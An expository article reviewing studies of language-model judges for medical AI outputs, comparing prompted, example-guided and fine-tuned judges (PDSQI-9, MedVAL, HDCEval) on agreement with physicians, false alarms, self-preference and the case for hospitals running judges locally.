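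The basic prompt named coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance as criteria. The detailed prompt defined each of them, told GPT-4 to work through them step by step, and explained how to check facts, spot invented content and weigh brevity against detail. GPT-4's agreement with the majority of the experts rose from 47.9% with the basic prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −7.7 to 15.5 points, so the extra guidance may have made no difference.

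The review by Li and colleagues includes two results from this study's detailed prompt, 83% agreement with at least one expert and 51% with the majority. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine don't report how often the basic prompt agreed with at least one expert, so the 83% is not evidence that the guidance helped.

Random guessing would also do well on that measure. All four experts gave the same verdict on only 19% of pairs, and a guess among the three possible verdicts would match theirs a third of the time. On the other pairs, the experts gave at least two different verdicts, so a guess would match at least one expert at least two thirds of the time. Overall, guessing would score at least 0.19 × 1/3 + 0.81 × 2/3, or about 60%.

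A fairer test leaves out one expert at a time and uses the majority of the other three as the standard. GPT-4 matched this standard on 47.0% of pairs, and the omitted expert matched it on 45.1%. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as an expert, but the experts hardly agreed with each other. The average kappa between two experts was 0.04 to 0.24, depending on the dataset. Despite its biomedical training, OpenBioLLM-70B did worst of the four judges tested, at 38.3%.

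On the three simpler datasets, GPT-4 agreed more often with two people without medical training (64%) than with the experts (51%). When GPT-4 and the laypeople both disagreed with the experts, they often preferred fluent wording or superficial detail, while the experts cared more about clinical accuracy.

The researchers also tested whether the system detects false statements in 150 summaries. They report a sensitivity of 65% for summaries of questions and 83% for summaries of conversations, with no false alarms. But each sensitivity is the average of two rates, the share of false summaries detected and the share of accurate summaries passed. With no false alarms, the second rate was 100%, so the system must have found only 3 of 10 false summaries in the first group and 2 of 3 in the second. These figures cover only one version of the judge, so they do not show whether the detailed prompt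 changed how many errors it missed or invented.

The study did not measure self-preference, and GPT-4 wrote none of the summaries. Its results still allow a rough check for family preference, because GPT-3.5 comes from the same developer as GPT-4. Excluding ties, GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5 34% of the wins, compared with 32% from the experts. The confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate preference.

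### Examples and clinical instruments

A prompt can also include cases that a person has already graded. Li and colleagues describe a judge for electronic consultations, in which a physician asks a specialist for written advice. The judge decides whether an AI model's advice agrees with the specialist's, and its prompt contains one case of agreement and one of disagreement. The disagreement might be that the specialist recommends stopping a drug while the model recommends a lower dose.

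Another option is to use a questionnaire already validated with clinicians. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) tested one, the PDSQI-9, on real patient records. It is meant for AI-written summaries of such records. Physicians rate whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible and succinct, whether it cites its sources and combines information well, and whether it contains stigmatising language. The last item is yes or no, and the other eight have five-point scales.

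Croxford, Gao and colleagues, in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, turned this instrument into a prompt. The judge received the patient's notes, the summary, the specialty of the physician who would read it and a definition of each score. Croxford and colleagues advise giving each scale a name that matches its direction, because a scale called "Implausible" on which 5 means very plausible could mislead a judge.

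They had 200 summaries that seven physicians had scored, and kept 40 for testing. For each test summary, they compared the physicians' median score with the median of seven runs of the judge, using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). An ICC of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly. The version they used ignores constant differences, so a judge that always scores one point too high can still reach 1.

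| Judge | Instructions only | With graded examples | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.803 | 0.818 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.698 | – | – |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.740 | 0.746 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.004 | 0.356 | 0.560 |

Adding graded examples to the prompt helped only o3-mini, by less than the margin of error, and made Llama useless as a judge. One possible reason is the prompt's length, which was already about 4,800 words without the examples.

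Having several copies of o3-mini discuss each summary did not help either (ICC 0.768). For one summary, the physicians' median score for organisation was 3, and a single o3-mini also gave 3 because one event was out of order. In the discussion, even the copy assigned the role of strict grader gave 5, which became the final score.

### Training on physicians' scores

Croxford and colleagues trained Mixtral and Llama on the other 160 summaries. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce individual physicians' scores. In the second step, direct preference optimization (DPO), the preferred scores for each summary were the physicians' medians, and the rejected scores were one point higher on each criterion. For example, if the medians were 3 for accuracy and 4 for thoroughness, the rejected scores were 4 and 5.

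This was meant to make the judges less lenient. But the worse verdict always had the higher scores, so a model could learn to score everything lower without getting better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

Llama improved the most but was still far behind the untrained o3-mini. Mixtral's gain of 0.013 is well within the margin of error, and after DPO its scores were still a median of one point higher than the physicians'. The ICC does not reflect this leniency, but Krippendorff's alpha does, because it counts a constant difference as disagreement. The trained Mixtral had an alpha of 0.459, compared with 0.677 for o3-mini.

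An open model that a hospital could run locally did better than the fine-tuned Llama without being fine-tuned as a judge. This model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 that DeepSeek had trained to reason, reached an ICC of 0.721, compared with 0.560 for the Llama.

GPT-4o wrote some of the summaries, and older Mixtral and Llama models wrote the others, so the researchers checked for self-preference. They found that the ICC of GPT-4o and Mixtral as judges did not depend on which model had written the summary. This is weak evidence against self-preference, because a judge that gave each of its own summaries an extra point could have the same ICC. GPT-4o also gave its own summaries lower scores than Mixtral gave them in 55% of the ratings, but Mixtral may just be a more lenient judge.

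The published results compare these judges before and after training only on their agreement with physicians. The researchers did not make the same comparison for self-preference, and they did not count faults that the judges invented.

### Training on artificial errors

Physicians' scores are expensive, so Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, trained judges without them. Their method, MedVAL, works in four steps:

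1. GPT-4o takes a medical text, such as the findings of an X-ray, and writes a summary or other output. It also writes a version with errors of a randomly chosen severity: none (0), low (0.33), moderate (0.67) or high (1).
2. GPT-4o then acts as the judge and estimates the severity of the errors in both versions.
3. A program compares these estimates with the requested severity and discards inconsistent examples.
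4. The researchers fine-tune a model on GPT-4o's assessments of the remaining examples.

The program in the third step calculates

consistency = 1 − [c² + (p − δ)² + (p − c − δ)²] / 6

where c is the estimated severity for the clean version, p is the estimate for the altered version and δ is the requested severity. Suppose GPT-4o has to insert a moderate error (δ = 0.67). If it then rates the clean version 0 and the altered one 0.67, the consistency is 1. If it overlooks the error and rates both 0, the consistency is 1 − (0 + 0.45 + 0.45)/6 = 0.85. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so the program discards the example. Of 2,000 examples, 1,131 passed.

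The filter produces cleaner labels, but it also removes many of the errors that GPT-4o fails to detect, so the new judge is trained on few of them. If GPT-4o accidentally puts a false statement into the clean version and then doesn't detect it, the example can pass the filter with the label "no risk".

For the test, 12 physicians rated the risk of 840 AI-written outputs on a four-level scale, with the top two levels counting as unsafe. Three of the six tasks, including translating hospital notes into Spanish, were not in the training data. The table compares each judge before and after training.

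| Judge | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9% → 92% | 4% → 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% → 79% | 35% → 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% → 84% | 36% → 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% → 85% | 19% → 17% |
| GPT-4o | 84% → 79% | 14% → 9% |

Aali and colleagues report that the average F1 score rose from 66% to 83%. Most of this gain comes from Llama-3.2-3B, which approved nearly everything before training. Without it, the average rises only from 79% to 83%.

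False alarms, shown in the second column, fell for four of the five judges. This column roughly measures invented faults before and after the change. But an output with a real, harmless error also counts as safe, so a judge can raise a false alarm by overestimating the harm of a real error. A judge can also flag an unsafe output for a fault that isn't there, which doesn't count as a false alarm. The physicians listed the errors in each output, so Aali and colleagues could have checked the judges' complaints against these lists, but they compare only the risk levels.

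In one of the researchers' examples, the X-ray findings mention no sign of pneumonia, but the summary calls the findings "suggestive of pneumonia" and places calcifications over the wrong artery. Before the additional training, GPT-4o missed both errors and objected to a correct statement that there was no opacity in the lungs. It found both errors after training. The researchers chose this example to illustrate an improvement, so it does not show how often training prevents false objections.

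Most of the improvement in Qwen3-4B came from its teacher, GPT-4o. Qwen's F1 score on the four risk levels was 0.428 before training, 0.511 after training on all of GPT-4o's examples, and 0.527 with the filter. When Qwen created and assessed the errors itself, the score rose only to 0.433. The training didn't help on every new task. On notes based on doctor-patient conversations, Qwen's score fell from 0.552 to 0.490.

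Aali and colleagues did not test for self-preference. A test would be useful because GPT-4o supplied both the texts and the labels, so the trained judges may have learned to favour the way GPT models write.

### A separate judge for each aspect

*Hierarchical Divide-and-Conquer for Fine-Grained Alignment in LLM-Based Medical Evaluation* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents HDCEval, a system that divides evaluation among three judges. One scores whether an answer addresses the patient's question, another scores its medical correctness, and the third scores its wording. Each judge applies three or four narrower criteria and gives reasons for its scores.

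All three judges started as MedLlama2-7B, a small medical model. MedLlama2 and three other models answered medical questions, and the researchers annotated 13,452 samples with help from AI. Doctors labelled 2,994 of these for the test, and the rest became training data.

After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained the judges with a variant of DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse verdicts. They made the worse verdicts by altering good ones, for instance by swapping the scores of two answers or the reasons for those scores. Suppose one answer gets 4 points because it names the right drug, and another gets 1 point because it leaves out the dose. Swapping the reasons keeps the scores correct but attaches each reason to the wrong answer. Training against such verdicts should discourage one kind of hallucination, in which a judge gives reasons that don't fit the text.

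The table shows averages over five kinds of medical task, calculated from the published results. The first three columns give the share of answer pairs that the judge ranked in the same order as the doctors. For the last column, doctors checked whether the judge's reasons about medical correctness matched those humans gave.

| Judge | Relevance | Correctness | Wording | Matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
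| MedLlama2 before training | 59% | 51% | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 77% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| HDCEval | 81% | 73% | 73% | 78% |

HDCEval did better than GPT-4 in all four columns, but in a blind comparison, doctors liked the two systems' evaluations about equally. The last column is the only before-and-after measure of a judge's reasons in any of these studies. It does not separate invented faults from missed ones, because either would make the reasons differ from the doctors'.

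The DPO step raised accuracy by only about 2 points, from 73.1% to 75.1%. On the relevance criteria, it also lowered average position bias from 32.5 to 28.3 and length bias from 31.5 to 27.3, presumably in percent.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues did not measure self-preference, although MedLlama2 wrote some of the answers that its trained versions then judged. Their data would allow a test that takes questions MedLlama2 and another model both answered badly, and compares how often the judge overrates each model's answers before and after training.

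### Trained judges and frontier models

Each study also tested at least one leading commercial model of its time without any training:

| Trained judge | Measure | Result | Untrained commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×22B (Croxford and colleagues) | ICC | 0.746 | o3-mini: 0.803 |
| Qwen3-4B (Aali and colleagues) | F1 on four risk levels | 0.527 | GPT-4o: 0.545 |
| HDCEval (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues) | Average pairwise accuracy | 75.4% | GPT-4: 71.0% |

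Only HDCEval outperformed the model it was compared with, which was the oldest of the comparison models. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B flagged as many unsafe outputs as GPT-4o without fine-tuning, but it raised more false alarms. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 notes were unsafe, each model would flag about 42 of them. Qwen would also flag about 236 safe notes, and GPT-4o about 132.

Training GPT-4o, a frontier model, raised its F1 score on the four risk levels from 0.545 to 0.587, but its accuracy in separating safe from unsafe outputs stayed at about 84%.

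The best evidence on newer models comes from Buckley and colleagues, who compared their fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter judge with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5. On four of five tasks, at least one of these three models, without fine-tuning, agreed with physicians at least as closely as the fine-tuned judge did, but it was not always the same model. By early 2026, newer models had therefore caught up with the fine-tuned judge on most of these tasks, though a hospital would still have had to find out which model suited which task. The strongest current models may do better.

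Small models have improved too. In the MedVAL test, Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning had an F1 score of 0.800 for classifying outputs as safe or unsafe. The older Llama-3.1-8B, which has twice as many parameters, scored almost the same (0.804) after fine-tuning.

### Why hospitals want a local judge

The main reason to run a judge on a hospital's own servers is privacy. A judge needs the patient's record to check a summary against it, and many hospitals are not allowed to send records to an outside company. A commercial model in a secure cloud can also avoid this problem, and Croxford and colleagues ran GPT-4o and o3-mini this way under US health privacy law, but not every hospital has such an arrangement. A method like MedVAL can bring the problem back, because a hospital that trained a judge on its own notes would first have to give them to the teacher model.

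A local model also stays the same until the hospital changes it. If a provider updates or withdraws a commercial model, scores from before and after the change may not be comparable, which would make it harder for a hospital to tell whether its AI-written notes are improving.

Privacy and a fixed version are reasons to use a local model, but not necessarily to train one. An untrained open model offers both.

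The cost of training weakens the financial case for fine-tuning a judge instead of prompting o3-mini. An evaluation by o3-mini cost about five cents, compared with $50 for a physician's time. Having all seven physicians score all 160 training summaries, at ten minutes each, would have taken 187 hours and cost $56,000, enough for more than a million o3-mini evaluations. Training Mixtral on two high-end graphics processors also took 24 hours for one supervised run and 60 hours for one DPO run.

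A local judge is more likely to be worthwhile when it checks every section of every note. Aali and colleagues suggest using small models for such routine checks and passing difficult cases to a frontier model. MedVAL is trained without physicians' labels, but testing any judge, trained or not, requires them.

Medical guidelines change, and a fine-tuned judge may go on applying the old ones. Suppose a new guideline lowers the starting age for a screening test from 50 to 45. A judge fine-tuned on older labels may mark down a note that correctly recommends the test to a 46-year-old. With a prompted judge, someone can add the new rule to the prompt the same day. A fine-tuned judge may also follow a rule added to its prompt, but if it doesn't, it has to be retrained on new labels.

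A judge may also work less well in another hospital because, as Li and colleagues note, hospitals differ in their patients, record systems, writing habits and policies. The Mixtral judge trained on records from Wisconsin had an ICC of 0.746 there, but 0.666 on 31 summaries based on records from elsewhere. The second test also used a different task and rubric, and o3-mini's ICC fell too, from 0.818 to 0.710, so the change of hospital may not be the main cause. On the new records, the trained Mixtral still had a higher ICC than the untrained one (0.596), although the confidence intervals overlap.
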